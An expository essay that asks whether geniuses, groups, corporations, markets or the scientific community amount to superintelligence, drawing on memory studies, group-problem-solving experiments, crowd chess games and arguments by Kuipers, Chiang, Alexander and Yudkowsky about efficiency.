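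Faloon was a keen runner, and he mainly memorized digits by turning them into running times. For example, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When the digits made no plausible time, he used ages or dates, so 893 became a very old man of 89.3. In an earlier report, Chase and Ericsson (1979) explain why this was not enough. If Faloon could hold seven items in mind and each item was a group of four digits, he should have got stuck at 28 digits. He got past that limit by deciding in advance how to arrange the groups. He put several groups of four together, then several groups of three, and later combined these sets into larger ones. A second student invented equally elaborate associations but never planned the arrangement, and got stuck at about 18 digits.

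After Faloon had practiced for three months, the researchers gave him letters instead of digits, and his span fell to about six consonants. His memory had not improved in general, and he couldn't encode consonants as running times. He was still far from his peak, but nothing he did later suggests that the result would have been different then. Even when he could recall 70 digits, he never put more than five in one group, and he rarely arranged more than four groups together. Chase and Ericsson concluded that short-term memory holds three or four units and that practice doesn't enlarge it.

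Ericsson became the leading advocate of the view that practice explains expertise. In *Expert Performance*, Ericsson and Charness (1994) argue that experts acquire skills that get around the basic limits of memory, usually through more than a decade of hard training. Hambrick, Macnamara and colleagues (2016) reply that practice leaves more than half of the differences among chess players and musicians unexplained. Faloon's case can't settle this, because an experiment on one student doesn't show how far others would get with the same effort. It does show that a tenfold improvement in one domain can leave a closely related one untouched, so an observer who tested only digits would have thought Faloon had one of the best memories in the world.

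### John von Neumann

The next candidate is someone with both a prodigious memory and the breadth that savants lack. The mathematician John von Neumann is probably the best example. In 1928 he proved the minimax theorem, which helped to found game theory and gave its name to the minimax procedure in chess programs. He also put quantum mechanics on a rigorous mathematical footing, described the design that most computers still follow, and helped to work out how to detonate a plutonium bomb. His colleague Herman Goldstine once tested his memory by asking how *A Tale of Two Cities* begins. Von Neumann recited it for ten or fifteen minutes, until Goldstine asked him to stop.

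The strict definition of superintelligence compares a candidate with the best person in each field, and von Neumann often had an equal or a superior. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who knew him from school, thought that nobody had a quicker mind but that Einstein's was deeper and more original. In 1930 Kurt Gödel announced that any consistent system of mathematics rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. Von Neumann had worked on closely related questions but missed this result. He saw its importance at once and soon derived a major consequence, but Gödel had already found it.

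Even when von Neumann was ahead, his lead was small. In 1931 he proved an important theorem about the long-run average behavior of moving systems. George Birkhoff heard about it, proved a stronger version within weeks, and published first. A lead of a few weeks is enough to make someone a great mathematician, but it is not a large margin.

Outside science, von Neumann's record was more ordinary. He was by most accounts a mediocre poker player, despite having worked out the mathematics of bluffing, and a terrible driver. He also argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom", and few people today would give von Neumann the highest rating for that.

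Long-term studies of very able children suggest that his range was unusual even among the gifted. In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 Californian children, most of them with IQs of at least 140. Many had successful careers, but none won a Nobel Prize. Terman's team had tested and rejected two boys, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

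A more selective study, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, began in 1971 and gave 12- and 13-year-olds a college entrance exam. Among 320 participants who scored at a level that about one child in 10,000 reaches, 44% had a doctorate or an equivalent professional degree by the age of 38, compared with about 2% of Americans. Even compared with children in the top 1%, the highest scorers later published more papers and obtained more patents. But most of them did well in one field. Those who were better at math than at verbal reasoning tended to go into science and engineering, while those who were better at verbal reasoning more often went into the humanities.

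A genius also has much the same kind of brain as everyone else. Nobody measured how many items von Neumann could hold in mind at once, but there is no reason to think he could hold ten times as many as Faloon. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.2 billion words in 50 years, which is less than half of English Wikipedia. Von Neumann no doubt read faster, but he had less time, because he died of cancer at 53. He could pass on what he had written and taught, but not his abilities.

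### How far is an average adult from Einstein?

Whether a genius is close to superintelligence depends partly on how wide the human range is. If ordinary people and Einstein are far apart in intelligence, a machine might take decades to get from their level to his, but if the gap is small, it could pass Einstein almost as soon as it passes them.

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) compares two imaginary scales of intelligence. The first, which matches most people's intuitions, puts chimpanzees at 30, an average adult at 100 and Einstein at 200. The second puts chimpanzees at 60, an average adult at 98 and Einstein at 100. A machine that gained two points a year would take 50 years to get from an average adult to Einstein on the first scale, and one year on the second.

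Alexander argues for the second scale on evolutionary grounds. He writes that it took about five million years to get from chimpanzees to humans, whereas Einstein was just a product of the ordinary variation among people. Brain size fits this argument, since a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but Einstein's weighed 1,230 grams, slightly less than the average for a man.

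Evolutionary time is a poor measure of intelligence, though, and the scale doesn't follow it consistently. It gives 30 points to the fifty million years between rats and chimpanzees but 38 to the five million between chimpanzees and average humans, presumably because humans can do so much more. But if a small biological change can produce the difference between termite fishing and space travel, the even smaller difference between an average person and Einstein might also matter a great deal.

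But the history of game programs suggests that crossing the range of human ability can take decades. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack entered a human chess tournament and drew one of its five games. Deep Blue beat Kasparov thirty years later. In Go, the best program of 1997 won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start, and no program beat a world champion until 2016. Alexander cites Go as an example of sudden progress because programs went from never having beaten a professional in an even game to beating one of the best players in the world within about six months. But they had taken almost two decades to get from the level of children to that of professionals.

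The number of years chess programs took to cross the human range mostly reflects how fast engineers and chips improved. AlphaZero crossed the whole range in less than four hours, using thousands of specialized chips that did not exist in Mac Hack's time.

Chess ratings are a better guide to the distance between an ordinary person and a genius. A casual adult player might have a rating of about 800, some 2,100 points below Carlsen's peak. Most of that gap comes from training, at least in the sense that Carlsen would also be a beginner without it. Training also took Faloon from average to world-class at remembering digits without changing his underlying memory. The animal scale is meant to measure what a mind can learn at all. No chimpanzee has learned to play chess, but most seven-year-olds can. By that standard, a casual player and Carlsen are close together. Both sides may therefore be right,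 one about the capacity to learn and the other about performance after years of practice.

Definitions of superintelligence concern performance, so the wide range is the relevant one. That doesn't mean a superintelligence would have to be as far above the best person as that person is above a beginner. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated *D* points below an opponent should score, on average, 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) points per game. Stockfish's estimated rating is about 770 points above Carlsen's peak rating, a little more than a third of the gap between the casual player and Carlsen. Even so, Carlsen could expect to score only about one point in a hundred games against it.

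## How far can a group of people outthink its best member?

Even von Neumann was only slightly ahead of his nearest rivals, so the obvious way to go well beyond the best human brain is to combine several brains. A group usually does better than its average member, but it is harder to say whether it can do better than its best member. The second question matters more here, because a group that only matches its best member adds nothing to what that person could do alone.

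A group can divide the work, pool what its members know, choose the best of several answers, average out errors, and catch mistakes. These methods suit different tasks, and most reach their limits sooner than one might expect.

### Dividing the work

Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. This is the simplest example in AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016), a survey of how groups outperform individuals. Seeing patients is a parallel task, which many workers can do at the same time. But treating any one patient is a serial task, in which each step depends on the one before, so a second therapist can't speed it up by holding the tenth session while a colleague holds the ninth.

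Amdahl's law gives the speedup from adding workers when only part of a project can be divided among them. If a fraction *f* of the work is serial, meaning it can't be divided, *n* workers finish 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*n*) times as fast as one. Suppose a job would take one person 100 days, and 10 of those days are serial. Ten people need 10 + 90/10 = 19 days, which is about five times as fast. A hundred people need 10.9 days. A million people still need slightly more than 10, so hiring can't speed up this job more than tenfold.

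The law also overstates what a group can do, because it leaves out the time people spend keeping one another informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred form 4,950. Fred Brooks, who ran the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

### Pooling knowledge and picking the best answer

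Dividing work mainly makes a group faster, while pooling knowledge gives it more breadth. A hospital can treat many more illnesses than any one of its doctors, and a quiz team can answer more questions than any one of its members. If four friends each have an independent 40% chance of knowing an answer, at least one of them will know it 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴).

This depends on the friends knowing different things. If they all know the same 40%, the team is no better than one of them. They also have to recognize the right answer when somebody offers it. If one friend knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the group has to believe her over a more confident friend who says it's Sydney.

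When everyone attempts the same problem and the group keeps the best attempt, adding people improves the result, but very slowly. If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 people is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, these are scores of about 149 and 173, so having a thousand times as many people raises the best score by about 24 points. On any one problem, the group does only as well as the person with the best answer. Over a series of problems, it outperforms its best member if different people have the best answers to different problems.

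### Averaging and voting

Averaging a group's guesses can produce a better answer than any member gave. At a country fair in 1906, the statistician Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox, and their average was within about a pound of the truth. Some guesses were much too high and others much too low, so the errors mostly canceled.

Averaging people's guesses cancels their errors less well when they make the same errors. If individual errors have variance *s*², and any two people's errors have correlation *r*, the average of *n* guesses has variance *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). Suppose a typical guess is off by 100 pounds. If the errors are independent, so that *r* = 0, the average of 100 guesses is typically off by only 10 pounds. If *r* = 0.2, it is off by 46 pounds, and asking a million people only brings that down to 45. The variance can't fall below *rs*², so when *r*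 = 0.2 even an infinite crowd is only as accurate as five people whose errors are independent. The errors of experts who trained at the same universities and read the same journals may well be more correlated than that.

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the equivalent result for voting in 1785. Suppose three independent voters are each right 60% of the time. All three are right 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, which makes the group far more reliable than any of its members. But if each of the 101 voters is right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and a larger crowd would do even worse.

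Real groups face a mixture of questions and often can't tell in advance which are misleading. Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018) quotes researchers who show that a moderately sized group can then beat both individuals and larger groups. For example, suppose each person has an 80% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 40% chance with a misleading one, and 80% of the questions are easy. One person gets 72% of all the questions right. A committee of 11 gets 84%, because it almost never misses an easy question and sometimes gets a misleading one right. A committee of 101 gets about 80%, because it gets almost all the misleading ones wrong.

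Voting also requires someone to propose the options. A large enough panel of physicists might have voted correctly on whether general relativity was true, but someone had to think of the theory first.

### Puzzles, twenty questions and codes

The psychologist Marjorie Shaw ran the classic experiment on whether groups solve problems that individuals can't. In 1932 she gave three puzzles to students in a social psychology class. Half of the class worked alone and half in groups of four. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two. All the missionaries can row, but only one cannibal can, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Across the three puzzles, the groups found correct solutions in 8 of 15 attempts, and the individuals in 5 of 63.

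A group of four has four chances to contain someone who can solve the puzzle, which is at least part of the reason groups look almost seven times as good in these figures. *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955) calculates how often groups would succeed if that were the only reason. If a person working alone solves a puzzle with probability *p*, a group of four should solve it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴, the same formula as for the quiz team.

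| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Expected success of groups if one able member is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands (another river crossing) | 3 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi (moving a stack of discs) | 2 of 21 | 2 of 5 | 33% |

The groups did a little better than the formula predicts on the first and last puzzles, but with only five groups this could easily be chance. The missionaries puzzle is the exception, since three groups solved it and no individual did.

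Lorge and Solomon's explanation is that different members can supply different halves of a solution. If 15% of people could solve both stages of a puzzle, 15% only the first and 15% only the second, then 61% of groups of four would solve it. In 13% of all groups, the members would solve it together although none of them could alone. Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to fit Shaw's results, so the fit is not evidence for them. The example still shows how a group can outthink its best member just by combining partial solutions.

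Shaw's groups also seem to have caught mistakes. In the jealous husbands puzzle, 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, while none of the groups did. AI Impacts reports that in a later part of the experiment, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the person who made the suggestion rejected it.

Donald Taylor and William Faust (1952) tested how group size affects performance at twenty questions. Groups did better than individuals, and groups of four failed less often than pairs but needed about as many questions. When the time spent by every member was added up, individuals used the least and groups of four the most.

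A better test compares a group with the best of an equal number of people working alone. *Three-person groups best for problem-solving* (Jarrett, 2006) describes such an experiment by Patrick Laughlin and colleagues. They gave 760 students a code in which ten letters stood for ten different numbers. On each trial, the students proposed a sum in letters, such as A + D, and received the answer in letters. They then guessed what one letter stood for and learned whether they were right.

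According to *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, groups of three, four and five cracked the code in fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals. They also proposed more complex sums, which can reveal more per trial. Groups of five did no better than groups of three, however. The results are good evidence that a group can outthink its best member, at least on a logical problem where everyone can recognize a good idea.

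### Do groups have an IQ?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use this pattern to measure general intelligence. If groups showed the same pattern, they would have something like an IQ of their own. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for it by studying 699 people in groups of two to five.

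In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in their scores, about as much as general intelligence does for individuals. The factor also predicted how well a group would play checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. The second study, of 152 groups, found a similar factor.

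Across both studies, this factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of the cleverest member (0.19). Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower if a few people did most of the talking.

*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies and found that Woolley and affiliated researchers had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had wholly or partly failed. In independent experiments by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, the members' average IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups.

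Later in 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others published a reanalysis of 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, which accounted for 44% of the variation. How a group worked together was about twice as important as its members' individual skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers worked.

Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that all 22 studies came from Riedl and Woolley's team, and that the analysis left out other people's studies, most of which have conflicting results. Their own experiment, on 29 groups of students, pointed to two factors, one closer to knowledge and the other to reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The experiment was small, but Riedl and Woolley's team now also reports more than one factor. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley,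 2025), which also analyzes 22 studies of 1,356 groups, finds a hierarchy of three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning.

Even if the general factor is real, it only compares groups with one another. Every group in these studies could have a measurable "IQ" and still do worse than its cleverest member would alone.

### The World against a chess champion

Groups in experiments are small and have a few hours at most. In each of two chess games, tens of thousands of members of the public played against one of the strongest players in history over several weeks, voting on every move.

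| | Garry Kasparov, 1999 | Magnus Carlsen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Players for the World | more than 50,000 | more than 143,000 |
| Starting position | standard | back-row pieces shuffled |
| How the World chose its moves | most votes | most votes within 24 hours |
| Advisers | four young experts, plus volunteers | five coaches |
| Chess engines | the World used them openly | against the site's default rules |
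| Length | 62 moves in four months | 32 moves in six and a half weeks |
| Result | Kasparov won | draw |

The World's success in 1999 owed much to one of its advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush. On the tenth turn, she found a strong move that nobody had played in a recorded game and persuaded 53% of voters to choose it. She then kept a running tree of everyone's suggestions and the best replies to them. Stronger players, including some Russian grandmasters, began sending her their analysis, and the voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

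Relying on Krush also hurt the World. Computers have since solved the endgame and shown that the World could still have drawn until its 54th move. Another adviser recommended a move that would have saved the game, but the voters followed Krush, who recommended a losing one. Kasparov said he had spent more time analyzing this game than any other. He also admitted to reading the World's public discussion during the game, which must have helped him.

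In its 2025 match preview, *Announcing*, Chess.com predicted that Carlsen would "almost definitely" win. On the fifth move, 35% of the World's voters chose a natural-looking bishop move that would have lost a piece. The better move won by only 700 votes, TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. The World cast about 508,000 votes over 32 moves, or roughly 16,000 a move, so most of the 143,000 players did not vote on most moves.

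*Magnus Vs. The World Update*, which coach Dane Mattson wrote under the name Fischwitsch, describes a long campaign to stop the voters from advancing a particular pawn. The coaches tried analysis, discussion and eventually memes, but the voters advanced it on move 12, to the coaches' despair. Carlsen was pleased until he realized that it was quite a good move. He had missed an idea three moves later that made the position equal.

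Chess.com's *Site Playing Rules* ban engines in vote games unless both sides agree to them, but some of the 143,000 people probably used them anyway. A few voters with engines would not have decided the game with their votes alone, but they could have posted persuasive comments.

One draw is weak evidence of how strong the World was, because even a player rated 200 points below Carlsen should average about a quarter of a point per game against him. Two similar games add a little more evidence. Anatoly Karpov easily beat an online crowd in 1996, and Viswanathan Anand beat nearly 70,000 people in 2024. Together, the four champions scored 3.5 points out of 4. By the standard rating formula, that score puts the crowds about 340 points below their opponents, at around 2,450, the level of a strong international master. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only four games, played under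 different rules. The crowds played far better than their average member, but probably no better than their strongest members.

### Do more scientists mean more science?

Scientists have had centuries to organize their work, and they use every method by which a group can gain from its size. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measured how much progress comes from adding researchers. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so research productivity, meaning each researcher's contribution to the growth rate, fell by a factor of more than 18. The paper found similar declines in agriculture and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

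This result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling a chip with a billion transistors adds far more transistors than doubling one with a few thousand, so in absolute numbers each researcher now adds more than ever. Economists naturally use percentages because they want to explain a steady rate of growth, but keeping that rate steady requires larger and larger absolute gains.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The commenter thinks science is badly organized. Researchers in each field have limited attention, so a few papers get most of the readers, and a brilliant result by an unknown author may go unnoticed. But historians who compile lists of great advances probably choose a similar number from each period, however much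 happened in it. If so, the number per scientist would fall whenever the number of scientists rose.

The rival explanation is that scientists made the easy discoveries first. Another commenter, who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, describes this happening within a few years. The first experiments won a Nobel Prize, though they were simple enough that many physicists could have done them. Before long, a publishable experiment required stacking several fragile sheets in the right places, attaching wires and then destroying the surface underneath. Physicists could no longer make a discovery by doing the simple experiments, just as nobody can discover general relativity again.

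Both explanations predict falling output per scientist, so we can't use the decline to choose between them. The graphene researcher argues that if additional scientists contribute almost nothing, shrinking science to its size in 1700 should hardly slow it down, which is very difficult to believe. On the other hand, better tools can make hard discoveries easy. Reading the first human genome took more than a decade, and a laboratory can now read one in a day. So the supply of easy discoveries isn't fixed, and some of the decline may still come from poor organization.

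If the problems have become harder, output per scientist can fall even when working together brings large gains. A fair test would compare today's scientific community with a smaller one working on the same problems, but there is no historical example of this.

Studies of individual teams avoid part of this difficulty by comparing large and small teams from the same period. *The increase in efficiency with size of research teams* (1973) found that output per member roughly tripled as teams grew from 1 to 50 people. That would make a team of 50 about 150 times as productive as one person, which is hard to reconcile with what Brooks saw at IBM. Large teams may be more efficient, but successful researchers also attract money and staff, so their productivity may have made their teams large.

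Larger teams also seem to do a different kind of work. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products, and scored each by how later work cited it. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the earlier work it built on, as if it had replaced that work, and as developing if they cite both. Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, and large teams more work that developed existing ideas.

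This could mean that committees suppress original ideas, or that some problems need many people. The 2016 paper announcing the first detection of gravitational waves had about a thousand authors. It confirmed a prediction that Einstein had made alone a century earlier, so it developed an old idea rather than replacing one. But Einstein had doubted that anyone would ever detect the waves, and no small team could have built the detectors.

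## Are companies, markets or the scientific community superintelligent?

Detecting gravitational waves is one of many things that institutions can do and individuals can't. Boeing designs airliners, drug companies run trials on thousands of patients, and markets supply cities with food from farmers the residents have never met. Some writers have concluded that superhuman intelligences already exist, and that they include the organizations most of us work for.

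### The case for

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers gives one of the most careful versions of this view. *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) starts from a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A large corporation does both. It has goals, makes plans and spends money to carry them out. It keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, though most is in the minds and habits of its staff. It reasons when someone proposes a decision and colleagues check the proposal against the company's goals.

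It is tempting to reply that only the people are doing any thinking. Kuipers answers with the example of Apple, which pushed out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. If Apple and Jobs had been the same agent, this would have been impossible. The executives who opposed Jobs had their own motives, of course, but Kuipers compares their struggle to the activity of neurons, which excite and inhibit one another until one option wins. (He doesn't extend this to tiny companies, whose decisions are simply their owners' decisions.)

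Kuipers calls corporations intelligent but not superintelligent. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that many organizations already exceed human intelligence and are working to increase their lead. It counts an organization's computers as part of the organization, so the size of the human skull does not limit the organization's thinking. An organization with money can also buy more computers and pay for AI research.

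The essay responds to Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI safety research institute. Muehlhauser had objected that organizations are not versatile enough, since they are rarely the best at things like composing music or writing novels. The essay replies that only skills relevant to an entity's goals should count. This can't be right, because it would make the chess engine Stockfish, which has no goals that call for music, as versatile as anyone.

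An organization can do at least as well as its best member at any task by giving that person the job, provided it can tell who the best member is. If it needs music written, it can hire a composer. Humanity as a whole includes the best chess player, the best surgeon and the best diplomat, so it can match the best individual in every field. In fields like aircraft design, it far surpasses any individual. Humanity therefore seems to easily meet the breadth condition that rules out chess programs and savants.

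Markets can solve hard problems without anyone in charge. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic example in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing or caring why it has become scarce. A planner deciding how much tin each manufacturer should give up would need to know an enormous amount about their businesses.

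### Ted Chiang's machines

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) compares corporations with the kind of AI that people fear. He discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI whose task is to pick strawberries and which ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such an AI could outwit humanity but never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realized that we already live among machines that lack this kind of insight, and "we just call them corporations". The people who run them are capable of insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He thinks the fear of superintelligence reflects the attitudes of technology billionaires, who assume that an AI would be as ruthless as they are.

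In his Slate Star Codex reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Scott Alexander accepts half of the comparison. Evolution optimizes for reproduction and corporations optimize for money, whatever the creatures or employees involved would prefer. Everyone at Facebook knows that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has little incentive to act on it. A superintelligent AI might similarly understand what people value without caring about it.

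Alexander objects to using the comparison to dismiss the danger from AI. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, but nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. He adds that the worry came from Bostrom, an Oxford professor, and Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley's tycoons took it up later. Some of his readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism. Most of the essay is about capitalism, but Chiang also suggests that the fears don't correspond to a real threat, and the comparison doesn't support that.

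Chiang's argument also implies that corporations are not superintelligent. He proposes insight as the best test of whether an AI thinks at a human level, and he thinks corporations fail it. If he is right, they have less insight than an average adult, and insight matters a great deal.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, observes in *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation?* that people who accept the comparison tend to split along political lines. Some conclude that corporations are the real danger, and others that AI will be no more dangerous than existing corporations. Both conclusions hold only if AI stays about as capable as a corporation, which is the point in dispute.

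### What a company can't do

Bostrom's example of something an institution can't do was hold a real-time conversation. A company can appoint a spokesperson who answers at the speed of one person, but she knows only a small part of what the company's staff know together. If a reporter asks an aircraft maker why a certain bracket in the tail is made of titanium, somebody in the company probably knows, but the spokesperson may need days to get the answer.

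Yudkowsky makes a more detailed case in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, published on Arbital, a website that explained AI and mathematics. He goes through the abilities one might expect of a superintelligence and asks which ones corporations have. He agrees that corporations are strongly superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel. For example, Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone.

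He thinks a company does about as well as its best member on work that people can't divide. He imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010, when programs were still much weaker than professionals. It could search its staff for the strongest player, and colleagues might help that person a little, but the team would still lose to the world champion. He also cites Kasparov's chess victory over the World team. The World's later draw with Carlsen does little to weaken the point.

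Humanity can always give a task to its best member, but this guarantees only a tie with that person, and a superintelligence must beat the best individual by a large margin in practically every field. Humanity without computers plays chess about as well as Magnus Carlsen. It can play as well as Stockfish by using Stockfish, but then the people add almost nothing. If using the program were enough to make humanity superintelligent at chess, a bakery that owned a superintelligent program would also count as superintelligent.

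Companies also have no basic advantage in speed, since dividing a job doesn't make anyone think faster. A company can train its managers, replace them or reorganize their departments, but it can't redesign their brains. In Yudkowsky's view, attempts at something similar tend to produce more bureaucracy. A company that buys AI systems partly escapes this limit, but again by relying on something other than its people.

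In a discussion of whether bigger organizations work better, one reader of the essay on organizations cites the physicist Geoffrey West, who found that larger cities tend to produce more per person, while larger companies tend to make less profit per employee. Profit is a crude measure of intelligence, but this result gives little reason to think that companies get cleverer as they grow. Another reader points out that organizations rule the world, which is true, but being powerful doesn't require being clever. Kuipers mentions that a corporation has no fixed lifespan, so it can benefit from compound interest for much longer than a person can. That could make it very rich even if it invested fairly stupidly.

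Yudkowsky thinks that business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that corporations are usually worse at it than their smartest employee. In a famous example, the Kodak engineer Steven Sasson built a digital camera in 1975, but the company went on depending on film for decades and filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Such stories are weaker evidence than they seem. In a company with 100,000 employees, somebody will have opposed almost any strategy, and if it fails, that person will seem to have been smarter than the company. To show that the company was worse than its smartest employee, one would have to identify that employee before the outcome was known.

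### Mistakes that an outsider can predict

In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Yudkowsky judges an agent by whether an observer can spot its mistakes in advance rather than in hindsight. He applies this standard separately to beliefs and strategies.

An agent is epistemically efficient, relative to you and within some domain, if you can't predict the direction of the errors in its estimates. A superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but if you had good reason to expect its estimate to be 10% too high, it could have used the same reasoning to correct the estimate. In symbols, let *A* be the agent's estimate of a quantity *X*, and *I* be everything you know. The agent is efficient if E[*X* | *A*, *I*] = *A*, which means that once you have heard its estimate, you have no reason to adjust it up or down.

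An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy achieves the agent's goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of. If *U*(*s*) measures how well the outcome of strategy *s* achieves those goals, the agent's chosen strategy *s\** satisfies E[*U*(*s\**)] ≥ E[*U*(*s*)] for every strategy *s* you can think of.

Short-term share prices are close to epistemically efficient. If everyone could see that a share selling for $100 today would sell for $110 next month, investors would buy it and the price would rise to about $110 at once. Prices still turn out to be wrong, sometimes disastrously, but hardly anyone can reliably predict the direction of the error. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500 index of large American companies, regularly finds that around nine in ten funds that try to beat the index fail over 15 years, partly because of their fees.

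But a share price is only an estimate, and Yudkowsky points out that markets don't choose strategies the way they estimate prices. Nobody knows how to spend $100 million to get a market to design a nuclear power plant so good that no engineer could suggest a better one. The stock market is therefore rather like a chess program, in that it is extremely hard to beat at one task and can't do most others.

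Chess programs are instrumentally efficient relative to ordinary players. If Stockfish retreats a knight for no obvious reason, an amateur should assume the move is good rather than attribute it to emotion. Yudkowsky didn't think the chess programs of the time were efficient relative to the best human players, who might occasionally find a better move if they had hours to think.

The Go program KataGo shows that a system can be much better than people without being efficient. When KataGo is 99% sure of winning but an opponent is about to capture a ring of its stones, a person who knows the trick can tell that the estimate is too high and suggest a better move.

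Companies are not efficient even relative to outsiders who know them only moderately well. Suppose a company would be worth $100 a share under a competent chief executive, but is worth $90 under the present one, an old friend of the chairman. As long as everyone expects him to stay, $90 is the right price. An investor who knows that he is bad at his job can't profit by buying a few shares, because they will stay at $90 until he leaves. When the board dismisses him, the price jumps to $100. The company had been making a mistake for years that outsiders could see, even though there was no predictable error in the market price.

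Someone could buy the company and fire him, but buyers usually have to pay well above the market price, which might use up the whole gain, so such mistakes can last. In August 2013, Microsoft's shares rose by about 7% on the day Steve Ballmer announced that he planned to retire as chief executive, adding nearly $20 billion to the company's value. Investors evidently thought the company could do better, though they may have been wrong about Ballmer.

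Large construction projects provide more systematic evidence. Bent Flyvbjerg (2014) reports in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects and Why* that nine in ten go over budget. Someone who knows nothing about dams or railways can therefore predict that the official estimate for one is too low, and will probably be right. Flyvbjerg thinks planners often underestimate costs deliberately to get their projects approved. If so, the institution acts on a number that someone inside it knows is false.

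A company can reduce such errors by letting its employees bet on questions like whether a product will be ready on time. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied such markets at Google, Ford and a third company in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). The markets forecast more accurately than the companies' experts, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower. Yudkowsky notes that very few companies use them, perhaps because the predictions tend to embarrass overconfident managers.

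We can't explain these mistakes away by supposing that the board's real goal was, say, to keep the chairman's friend happy. If we infer an agent's goals from whatever it does, then everything it does counts as efficient, even when a man locks himself out of his house. Kuipers does argue that American law lets directors consider employees, customers and the community as well as shareholders, so a company's goals are harder to pin down than a chess program's.

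### Is efficiency too high a standard?

Yudkowsky concludes that corporations are not superintelligences because they are not efficient. A commenter on the same page thinks this misses the point of the comparison, because efficiency roughly means being smarter than people in every way, and most arguments about superintelligence need only a system that is smarter in some ways. The commenter writes that being smarter in every way is sufficient for many interesting effects, "but not a necessary condition for almost anything". For example, an AI could transform the economy, or become dangerous, while making mistakes that people could predict.

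If this is right, a company can be inefficient and still be a useful model for thinking about AI. The commenter believes people reason better about AI when they imagine an idealized corporation rather than an idealized human. A reliable way to keep an organization's goals in line with society's might also work for AI. Someone replying in the same discussion concedes that people often assume more efficiency than their arguments need, but defends the concept as a compact way to distinguish an important superintelligence from something much weaker, such as a corporation.

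The commenter is right about the comparison. The inference from "inefficient" to "not superintelligent" also has a gap, because none of the usual definitions mentions efficiency. A machine that greatly outperformed every human expert in every field would still be a superintelligence if it always overestimated the rainfall in Peru.

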